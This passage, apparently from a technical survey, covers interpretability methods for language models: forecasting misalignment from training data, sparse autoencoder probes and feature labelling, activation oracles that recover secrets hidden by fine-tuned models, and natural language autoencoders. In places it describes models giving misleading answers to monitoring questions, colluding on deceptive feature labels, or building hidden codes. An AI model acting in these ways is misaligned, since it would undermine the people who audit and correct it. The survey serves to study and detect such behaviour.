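where $a_i$ is the average activation over the training reply and $a_i^0$ is the average over the model's own reply to the same prompt. Suppose two training replies have projections of 3.1 and 1.4, and the model's own replies have 1.1 and 1.0. The differences are 2.0 and 0.4, so $\Delta$ is 1.2 and the data should push the model towards the trait. If the model already wrote replies like those in the data, $\Delta$ would be close to zero, and training should change little.

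Generating a reply to every prompt is slow, so *DataShield* (2026) replaces $a_i^0$ with the activation at the prompt's last token and uses a direction for complying with requests. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 1,000 examples that the method rated riskiest made attacks on it succeed far more often, while training on the 1,000 rated safest preserved its safety. This result is useful for filtering data, but it is weaker evidence about datasets in the middle of the range, which are the ones a developer would find hard to judge.

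Predicting behaviour from a direction measured before training assumes that the direction still represents the same trait afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some evidence for this, since vectors taken from early in OLMo 3's training still steered the finished chat model towards the same traits.

A bigger problem is that $\Delta$ doesn't account for the training method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses an experiment in which other researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the same insecure code in two ways. The model moved along the persona direction when they trained only a small set of added weights, but not when they updated all the weights. $\Delta$ depends only on the data and the original model, so it gives the same forecast in both cases and must be wrong about the direction of movement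 in one of them.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) accounts for the training method by measuring how much a shift along the persona direction would affect the training loss. Across four datasets, this measure tracked how the models ranked by misalignment. But it is taken from the model after training, so it is not yet a forecast. With only four datasets, even a perfect ranking would occur by chance one time in 24.

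It is also unclear whether such forecasts need activations. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of over 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would increase a fault such as flattery or deception. The fault increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always answering "no" is about 78% accurate. Seventeen leading language models had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.65 when simply asked for a probability.

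The best forecaster scored 0.801 on datasets and stronger models that it had not trained on. A language model reads a sample of the data and rates how strongly and how broadly the data encourages a bad behaviour. A logistic regression then combines these two ratings with how often the behaviour usually appears and how often the target model showed it before training. The forecaster uses no activations, so it also works on models whose internals are private.

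Chen and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. Always forecasting 22% would score about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78). Their forecaster scored 0.134, a modest improvement. GPT‑5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers, ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its probabilities were less accurate than the constant 22% forecast, with a Brier score of 0.206.

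The outcomes in this benchmark are answers to multiple-choice questions, which may differ from behaviour in conversation. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to filter a real dataset, the filtered data caused less misalignment on those questions, but in long simulated conversations the benefit was within the margin of error. Nobody has compared a persona vector with this forecaster on the same cases, so there is no good evidence on what the activations would add.

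### Trusting a forecast on new tasks

Forecasts are also less accurate on data that differs from the training data. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters on two of their three datasets and tested them on the third. For repeated answers, the correlation was 0.242 on checking facts against Wikipedia, 0.118 on maths word problems and 0.005 on logic puzzles. After at most about 600 further training steps on the new dataset, the correlations rose to 0.539, 0.193 and 0.438. The forecasts about removed parts of the prompt transferred better, with correlations of 0.368 to 0.650 before further training. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on maths works on code.

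Further training is an acceptable fix when labels are easy to produce. A computer can check whether two answers match, so an operator with a new task can generate labels overnight. Further training is a much worse fix for rare or dangerous behaviour. Ten runs per prompt will almost never show behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, so estimating such rates requires different methods.

Levy and colleagues argue that people want explanations of an AI system largely to predict what it will do, so one might as well train a system to make those predictions directly. This seems right where outcomes arrive quickly and mistakes do little harm, such as when choosing which model should answer a maths question. The operator can check the predictions against outcomes and stop using them when they fail, whether or not anyone knows why they worked.

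De Negri and colleagues cite a hospital example of how this can go wrong. A widely used model for predicting sepsis had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions, 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 on those made before doctors had ordered the first relevant test or treatment. The model's predictions apparently reflected, partly, the doctors' own suspicions. To discover this, someone had to suspect it and separate the predictions by time, but didn't need to understand the model's internal workings.

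Researchers can run the same kind of check on a language model if they can guess what the forecast might depend on. For instance, they could compare loops with normal answers of the same length, or repeat a persona forecast with a different training method. A forecast of a serious failure that has never happened is harder to defend because there are no outcomes to score it against. Researchers would have grounds to trust it only if the same method had a good record of predicting milder failures and they had some reason to think that the same signal precedes the serious one.

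## Using and labelling features found by a sparse autoencoder

A researcher training a probe or a forecaster has to choose in advance what it should detect. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of features from unlabelled activations without that choice, so the dictionary may contain patterns that nobody had thought to look for. Researchers can feed the features into a classifier as they are, or first try to find out what each one means.

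### From an activation to a few features

An SAE is a small neural network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A feature fires when its strength is above zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has entries. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied an SAE with 16,384 features for activations of 3,584 entries. Typically fewer than 1% of an SAE's features fire on a given input.

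Training has to balance accurate rebuilding against using few features. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, give the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the features. Suppose the activation is (3.4, 3.7), the dictionary has three features, and the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero.

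| Feature | Encoder weights | Offset | Before ReLU | Strength | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| B | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 5 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Only C fires, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, the loss is 0.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.25. An encoder that gave A a strength of 3.4 and B a strength of 3.7 would reconstruct the activation exactly, but its loss would be 0.2 × 7.1 = 1.42, so training favours the less accurate reconstruction that uses only C. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the losses would be 0.75 and 0.71, and training would favour the exact reconstruction. Some SAEs have no penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the largest strengths, setting the rest to zero.

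The remainder that the decoder fails to rebuild is (0.4, −0.3). In general, $x = \hat{x} + e$, where $e$ is the remainder. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, write it as a separate term and assume that it is small. A small remainder can still be important, because the loss depends on its size and not on what information it carries. If it contains a faint pattern that matters for safety, a monitor that uses only features will miss that pattern.

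Other dictionaries are also possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that if two features always occur together in the training data, no method based on rebuilding activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For instance, if every threat in the data came in an email, an SAE might learn a single feature for threatening emails. Earlier studies also found that nominally identical training runs produce different sets of features. A feature therefore reflects one way of dividing up the activations, which may differ from how the model itself divides them.

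### Features as inputs to a classifier

A classifier can use features that nobody has described. A researcher runs two groups of labelled texts through the model and the SAE, finds the features whose average strength differs most between the groups, and fits a logistic regression using only those features.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations. They used 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data and measured it on test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe on 14 tasks, but making SAE probes available slightly lowered average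 test performance.

The researchers expected SAE probes to do better when the data was poor, since a few meaningful features should leave less room for fitting noise. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the examples, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. On eight datasets with altered test data, such as translated sentences, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

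Some of the chosen features were irrelevant. Those in a probe for the phrase "living room" included one that seemed to detect materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that a language model judged most relevant raised the AUROC on the altered data by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another. On a third task, Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the probe needed all eight of its features.

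Most of these tests used only the activation at the last token. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) got better results by using every token. Their SAE for GPT‑4o had about 512,000 features, of which 64 fired on a typical token. They used maximum pooling, which keeps each feature's highest strength in the text, and trained a classifier on the 1,000 features that differed most between the groups.

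SAE probes were compared with three alternatives: an ordinary probe on the last token, a "prompted probe", and asking the model directly. Like the follow-up probes for lies, a prompted probe adds a question, but the question is about the text, such as whether it contains violence, and the probe uses the activation just before the model answers. The four tasks were detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews.

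Prompted probes generally needed the fewest labelled examples. With enough examples, SAE probes did about as well, and all three kinds of probe could beat the model's own answer, by the widest margin when detecting factual errors. Combining SAE features with a prompt added little. SAE probes beat ordinary probes on most tasks but did worse on film reviews when data was scarce, apparently because the last token summarised the sentiment and the other tokens mostly added noise.

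Taking the maximum over tokens helped with SAE features but made probes on raw activations worse, which fits the earlier point that a single entry of a raw activation means little. With plenty of training data, harassment classifiers gave competitive results using as few as ten features, so a person could inspect every input to such a classifier.

Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on English text and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on one conversation format and tested them on another. For a given accuracy on familiar data, SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data in two of four comparisons. Prompted probes matched or beat ordinary probes in all four. Together with Kantamneni and colleagues' results, this is fairly good evidence that using an SAE does not solve distribution shift.

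SAE features seem most useful in a monitor when the signal may be anywhere in a text, labelled examples are plentiful and resemble the monitored traffic, and running the model again on an added question would take too much compute. Tillman and Mossing also warn that a model might recognise a monitoring question and deliberately give a misleading answer, while a probe that uses the original run gives it no such cue. But the case for SAEs is weaker than Tillman and Mossing's comparison suggests, because it did not include an attention probe, and Kantamneni and colleagues report that simpler methods achieved similar results when they too used several tokens. Tillman and Mossing also mention that a much smaller model trained specifically for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods, although its training data was different and larger.

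Counting how often features fire is enough to detect some properties of a text. In a small Llama model, Andrylie and colleagues found 540 features that each fired mainly on one of 15 languages. They identified a text's language by picking the one whose features fired most often. This worked about as well as fastText, a standard tool that uses only the text. The result suggests that the features track language fairly reliably, but someone who only wants to identify languages would have no reason to use them instead of fastText.

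### Writing and scoring a description

A feature that serves as a lead needs a description, and there are far too many features for people to describe. In 2023, Bills and colleagues proposed having a language model write and test descriptions of single neurons in GPT‑2, and other researchers soon applied the method to SAE features. Andrylie and colleagues used a version with these steps:

1. Run many texts through the model and record where the feature fires.
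2. Give GPT‑4.1 the 40 passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and ask it to describe what they have in common.
3. Give a language model the description and 100 new passages, 50 on which the feature fires and 50 on which it doesn't, and ask it to say which are which.
4. Compare its answers with the recorded activations.

In a test called detection, the judge uses a feature's description to decide whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether it fires on particular highlighted words. A description can do well on detection and badly on fuzzing if it gets the topic right but not the specific words the feature fires on.

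Suppose the description is "mentions of frozen food". The judge picks out 38 passages, and the feature fires on 32 of them. Precision is the share of these picks that are right, 32/38 or about 0.84. Recall is the share of the 50 firing passages that the judge finds, 32/50 or 0.64. The judge also correctly rejects 44 of the other 50 passages, so its accuracy is (32 + 44)/100 = 0.76, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

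These numbers are close to real ones. The 540 language features had an average precision of 0.85, recall of 0.64 and accuracy of 0.74. Andrylie and colleagues conclude that most of the descriptions are faithful. That seems generous, because each feature fires on half of its test passages but on far fewer passages in ordinary text. There, most of the judge's picks could be false alarms, as with monitors for rare attacks. If the frozen-food feature fired on 1% of passages, only about 5% of the picks would be right at the same error rates.

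Describing and scoring the 540 features cost about $50, of which $45 was for scoring. The model's SAEs contain about two million features, so processing them all at the same rate would cost roughly $190,000. A researcher who skipped the scoring would pay about a tenth of that but would not know which descriptions to trust.

### When a high score misleads

Descriptions are based on passages on which a feature fires, so they don't show whether it also fires on other passages of the same kind. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without using descriptions. They showed a language model 15 passages on which a feature fires and asked for ten similar ones. They then measured the share of the new passages on which the feature fired, which they call its sensitivity.

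Of the features tested in an SAE with a million features, 1,347 had description scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. People compared the new passages with the originals without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the passages that failed to trigger a feature "indistinguishable" from the originals, and 83% of those that triggered one, so the quality of the new passages does not explain the failures.

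These failures affect only about 6% of the well-described features, but they matter a lot for monitoring. If a feature described as "harmful requests" fires on only some harmful requests, an alarm based on it will miss the others. One known cause is that a narrow feature can take over part of a broad one. For example, a mathematics feature may not fire on algebra because a separate algebra feature fires instead. Bigger dictionaries made the problem worse. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million.

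Many features can also share a description. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined, in two models, 722 features that experts had described by hand. The experts used 235 different descriptions, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The most common description, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features. The experts distinguished between some of these in additional notes, for instance by recording that a feature fired in algebra or in scientific writing.

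The 82.1% probably overstates the problem. It includes features in different layers and even in different models, which nobody would confuse in practice, and the experts had described many features related to the same few topics. But the problem also occurs within a single layer, where ten features had the description "she" and nine had "he". If a researcher reports that a model used its "she" feature, readers can't tell which of the ten it used or whether the others do something different.

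If two features fire on nearly the same passages and have the same description, both get a high detection score, so the scores do not reveal that the description fails to distinguish them. McCann proposes giving a judge the description and two passages, one that triggers the feature and one that triggers only a similar feature, and asking which passage triggers the feature. If one feature fires on plural nouns in algebra and the other on plural nouns in biology, the description "plural nouns" fits both passages, so the judge would choose correctly about half the time. "Plural nouns in algebra" would do much better. McCann estimates that the test costs about 32 times as much as an ordinary score and has not yet run it.

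McCann also cites work that found similar description scores for SAEs trained on real language models and on models with random weights. A random model has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on the words in the text, so a description of those words can presumably score well. A high score therefore shows at most that the description predicts when the feature fires, and is not evidence that the model uses the feature.

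### Finding the faulty step

When a feature's description scores badly, the cause may be the SAE, the model that wrote the description or the model that judged it. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a visual tool that helps people work out which. For each feature, it shows 20 passages, descriptions from three language models and three scores for each description. In a trial, three experts each spent about two hours sorting features into five categories. A classifier trained on their decisions then sorted the rest of the 16,384 features.

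| Diagnosis | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| No coherent pattern in the passages | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Description missed a pattern in spelling or wording | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Description missed a topic, domain or tone | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the second and last categories to the SAE. If so, most of the failures came from the features themselves, and better descriptions would not have fixed them. In one case, a feature fired on "station", "static", "Stanford" and apparently every other word beginning with "sta" except "state", which had its own feature. Each description seemed accurate until the expert saw the two features side by side.

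The percentages are much less certain than they look. The experts each diagnosed only about 100 features themselves. Kim and colleagues compared the diagnoses with those of one of the paper's authors, who had more time and the help of Claude Opus 4.8. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weights the five categories equally, the experts' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's only 0.23 to 0.29. The comparison included unusually difficult features, so the classifier may do better on the others.

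The trial also shows the danger of relying on scores without human inspection. A rule that used only the tool's default cut-offs correctly identified 10% of the features that had no coherent pattern and classified 58% of them as well explained. Experts correctly identified 67% to 87% in their sessions. A stricter cut-off might have done better, since the rule accepted any average score above 0.35, although guessing gives 0.5.

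Using language models to both write and judge the descriptions adds a further risk. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that language models can coordinate to describe features deceptively. An auditor who uses one model to label another's features would have to consider whether the labelling model is trustworthy too.

### Newer ways to describe a feature

A language model can test its descriptions of features by experiment. In *SAGE*, GPT‑5 proposes four descriptions of a feature, writes texts that should trigger the feature if each description is right, and checks whether the feature fires. It then accepts, revises or rejects each description. For example, one feature of the model Qwen3-4B had been described as detecting English contractions ending in "n't". It did not fire on "won't" or "don't", and turned out to detect only "can't".

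Han and colleagues compared the results with descriptions produced by the ordinary method, also using GPT‑5. On layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, the share of texts written from the description that triggered the feature rose from 0.12 to 0.67, and accuracy in predicting when the feature would fire rose from 0.52 to 0.68. The gains were much smaller for some layers of Qwen3-4B, where prediction hardly improved. With only ten features per layer, the individual figures are rough, but the large gains suggest that many low scores result from poor descriptions.

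Researchers can also examine a feature without using any text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiply a feature's encoder weights by the model's starting list for each token, which shows which tokens tend to switch the feature on. They also multiply the feature's direction by the weights the model uses to choose its next token, which shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen" more likely.

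Liu and Deng found that about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models promoted a clearly related group of tokens, though this share depends on a cut-off they chose. They also compared removing one of these features with removing a comparable feature that had no clear group. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing the feature with a clear group changed the model's score for its top token more. The remaining features may do something other than promote words, such as changing which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. A description based only on the passages that trigger a feature would not reveal that role.

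A third approach trains a model to describe features directly. In *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), researchers add a feature's direction to the activations in a middle layer while the model reads a fixed request for a description. Training adjusts the later layers until the model reproduces existing descriptions. The model can then describe new features without a search for passages that activate them, which saves most of the computation. Related tools use the same idea to describe whole activations.

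Trained on 48,000 examples, a 27-billion-parameter model agreed with the existing descriptions of new features 52% to 56% of the time on broad samples from layer 16. Agreement was lower in later layers and in smaller models, and fell to about 5% in the last layer tested on a 1-billion-parameter model. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not prove that a description is correct, because the existing descriptions came from the ordinary method. They also trained and tested on features whose descriptions had passed a quality filter, so the results provide little evidence about the features that most need a new method.

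### What a low score means

Researchers can run several checks to tell whether a bad description, an artefact or a concept without a word is behind a low score, although none is decisive:

| Check | Bad description | Artefact of the SAE | Concept without a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the description by experiment | Score rises | Score stays low | Score stays low |
| Generate similar passages from examples | Feature fires | Feature rarely fires | Feature may fire |
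| Train another SAE | Feature recurs | Feature may disappear | Feature recurs |
| Change the feature's strength in the model | Reproducible effect | Little more effect than a random change | Reproducible effect |

The last two checks correspond to the criteria that Pierucci and colleagues proposed for finding concepts that humans lack. The second check is useful because it works without a description of the pattern. If a language model can continue a pattern that nobody has described well, the pattern is probably real.

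Tian and colleagues looked at features with high sensitivity and low description scores. Most seemed to have an ordinary meaning when a person inspected them, and their low scores came mainly from noise in the automatic test. This is some evidence that concepts that we have no words for are rare among features that fire often. However, the method excluded features that fire rarely or depend on a longer passage. These made up 79% of the features in the million-feature SAE.

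Kim and colleagues classify the features with no coherent pattern in DECODE as failures of the SAE, but the experts saw only 20 passages for each feature and had at most a few minutes to find a pattern. They would have found none whether the feature was an artefact, a mix of several ordinary concepts, or a distinction no person would notice. Kim and colleagues did not test whether these features recur in other SAEs or affect what the model does. Until someone does, an auditor who ignores every feature without a good description may be discarding mostly noise, but would also discard any concept that people cannot name.

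## Translating activations into text

SAEVerbalizer has a language model describe one feature at a time. Researchers can also give a language model a whole activation, which combines many features with whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct, and have the model describe it or answer questions about it. They don't have to build and label a dictionary of features first, and an auditor can read the result directly. But a language model can write a fluent, specific description even when it has misread the activation, so the main difficulty is knowing how much of the text to believe.

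### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) builds its oracles by adding a small set of trainable weights to a copy of the model under study.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a model has taken a film review to be positive. They run the model on the review and record its activations at three tokens in layer 18. The oracle's prompt then consists of the layer number, three question marks as placeholders, and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle does not get the review itself. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds one recorded activation at each placeholder:

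$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$, $v_i$ is the recorded activation, and the double bars stand for length. If $h_i$ is (3, 4), its length is 5. A recorded activation of (0, 20) has the direction (0, 1), so the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). A recorded activation of (0, 2) would give the same result, because the formula uses only the direction of $v_i$. This lets the oracle accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without any adjustment.

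Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples from three kinds of task:

- answering questions about a conversation's system prompt, such as one that tells the model to talk like a pirate
- answering yes/no questions adapted from seven existing classification datasets
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the tokens whose activations it received

The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Training took 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

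The tests were very different from the training tasks. Several used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret. In a game called Taboo, for example, a model gives hints about a secret word but never writes it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models, and the secret appeared nowhere in the text. It named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for inspecting a model's internals. When the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

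On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did at least as well as the best text-only method. That method starts a new user message with words like "The secret is" and lets the model complete it.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on invented biographies of 100 people. They then recorded activations while a model processed only "My name is" and one of the names, and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favourite food. For the open models, the oracle answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a copy without the oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered correctly 35% of the time. When asked directly, the open models answered over 80% of such questions correctly. The oracle therefore recovered only a small part of what the models had learned, though some of the missing facts may not have been in the recorded activations.

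### Better training and better scoring

An oracle's answer can be correct without revealing anything about the model's reasoning. The oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that text, which anyone with the transcript could do just as well. This problem is known as text inversion.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with better training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also trained on text that the model under study had written, used activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and added the activations at twice the strength.

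Together, these changes raised the oracle's score on AObench, a benchmark built by Bauer and colleagues, from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. The oracle at first invented details more often, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to it making more specific claims. With the remaining changes, its score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. They describe the gains in capability as marginal and the oracle as considerably easier to use.

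They also found that some earlier criticism of oracles resulted from how the answers were scored. When asked whether a model was flattering its user, an oracle built on Qwen tended to answer "No" whatever the activations contained, and its accuracy was at chance level (0.50). But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83, so its scores contained the information and the implicit cut-off was wrong, as with some of the lie-detecting probes.

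Sampling several answers helps filter out guesses. On Taboo, Bauer and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. Without the filter, 46.6% of answers were right. The filter kept answers to only 19.4% of the questions, but 94.3% of those answers were right. From 1,000 questions, an auditor would get about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong. The filter is worth using if each wrong answer would take hours to investigate. However, it discards more right answers than it keeps, so the lack of an answer is not evidence that a model has no secret.

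Bauer and colleagues say that even the improved oracles are often unnecessary, because in many settings a person could reach the same insight by reading the chain of thought. Further training on narrow tasks also consistently failed to make their oracle better than a linear probe. They think oracles are more useful for open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning, and for models that do much of their computation without writing it down.

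### When the oracle leaves something out

Repeated sampling can't reveal a mistake that an oracle makes every time. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found such a mistake by accident. They expected to make oracles better at reading a particular model but made them worse.

Each copy of Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned to play Taboo with one of five secret words, and a separate oracle was trained on its activations. One would expect the oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be best at finding "leaf". The table shows how often different oracles found the secret word in models that were trained only on the game and gave helpful hints.

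| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracles differed only in which model supplied the activations. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. All the oracles did worse on models trained to refuse requests for the secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller there.

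The missing word was apparently still present inside the oracle. Probes on the oracle's own late-layer activations identified which of the five words was the secret far more often than chance. Removing the oracle's added weights from layers 18 to 23 also made the oracle more likely to give the right word. However, the probes might identify the particular fine-tuned model instead of the word, a concern Bersia and Gaintseva raise about similar probes on the original activations.

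The paper doesn't establish why training had this effect. One plausible explanation is that the secret left a trace in all the training activations, whatever the right answer was, so the oracle learned to ignore it. If so, an oracle might also learn to ignore a hidden goal that influences a model in every conversation. An auditor could reduce this risk by training the oracle on an earlier version of the model that doesn't have the goal.

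The evidence comes from one small model and five words, and the 94% is not necessarily typical. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle scored 21% on Taboo models built on a different model. Ordinary conversation made up 90% of those Taboo models' fine-tuning data, which probably made the secret harder to read.

### Turning an activation into text and back

An oracle answers only the questions someone thinks to ask, and a question can suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether a model believes its user is Russian, the oracle can answer "yes" based on the question alone. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a specific question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) fully describes the tool, which helped Anthropic explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered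 English questions in other languages.

An NLA consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives a fixed request for a description, in which the activation takes the place of one token's starting list of numbers. It writes four or five short passages, up to about 500 tokens in total.
- The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description and tries to produce the original activation.

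The reconstructor has nothing to go on except the text. Write $h$ for the activation, $z$ for the description and $\text{AR}(z)$ for the activation that the reconstructor produces. Training minimises the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which He and Jiralerspong also used to score their forecasts. If the reconstruction error is 0.15 and the variance of the activations is 0.50, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

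The error can be low even when the text is false or unreadable, and two copies of a model produce nonsense before they are trained, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the four or five things a language model would most need to represent to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. At this stage, the verbalizer is only learning to imitate Claude's guesses about what another model is representing.

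Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor recover the original activation. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from each one. If one description gives an error of 0.10 and another gives 0.20, training makes descriptions like the first more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from how it wrote after the warm start.

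This raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. The FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps raised it by about the same amount.

The method takes a lot of compute. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. After training, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about five million tokens. Beyond roughly 10,000 tokens, auditors have to choose which parts of a transcript to examine.

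### Hidden codes and false claims

Training could in principle lead the verbalizer and the reconstructor to use a private code in which, for instance, the order of the passages carries information that no human reader would notice. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages, paraphrased them or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but cutting also removes real content.

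This is fairly good evidence that these NLAs rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text. But in some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce a hidden code.

False claims are a much bigger problem in practice. The researchers ran an NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims in each description that someone could check against the text. A substantial share of these claims were false. On a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. Like this one, most false claims were related to the text's subject. Descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about names, titles and quotations.

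The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, while the FVE about doubled. Descriptions became more informative on tests where the researchers knew what the activation should contain, but some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on classification questions. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all these tests, so they are useful mainly for comparing versions of an NLA.

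An auditor could not rely on the reconstructor to decide which claims to believe, because the effects of deleting claims from individual descriptions were too noisy. In principle, deleting a claim that has nothing to do with the activation should not raise the reconstruction error. On average, deleting true claims did raise the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated false claims.

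A more practical way to judge a claim is to check whether it recurs across descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA separately on each of the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims recurring in several descriptions were more likely to be true. The ten descriptions are not independent evidence, though, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, and the same verbalizer could misread it in the same way each time.

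All of these checks concern claims about the text, which an auditor could verify by reading it. But an auditor uses an NLA to learn what the text does not contain, such as a plan or a suspicion of being tested. Nobody can check claims about these against the transcript, and they may be false at a different rate than claims about the text. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could infer a likely plan that the activation does not contain.

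### Editing a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Changing the model's activations tests a claim about its plans more directly.

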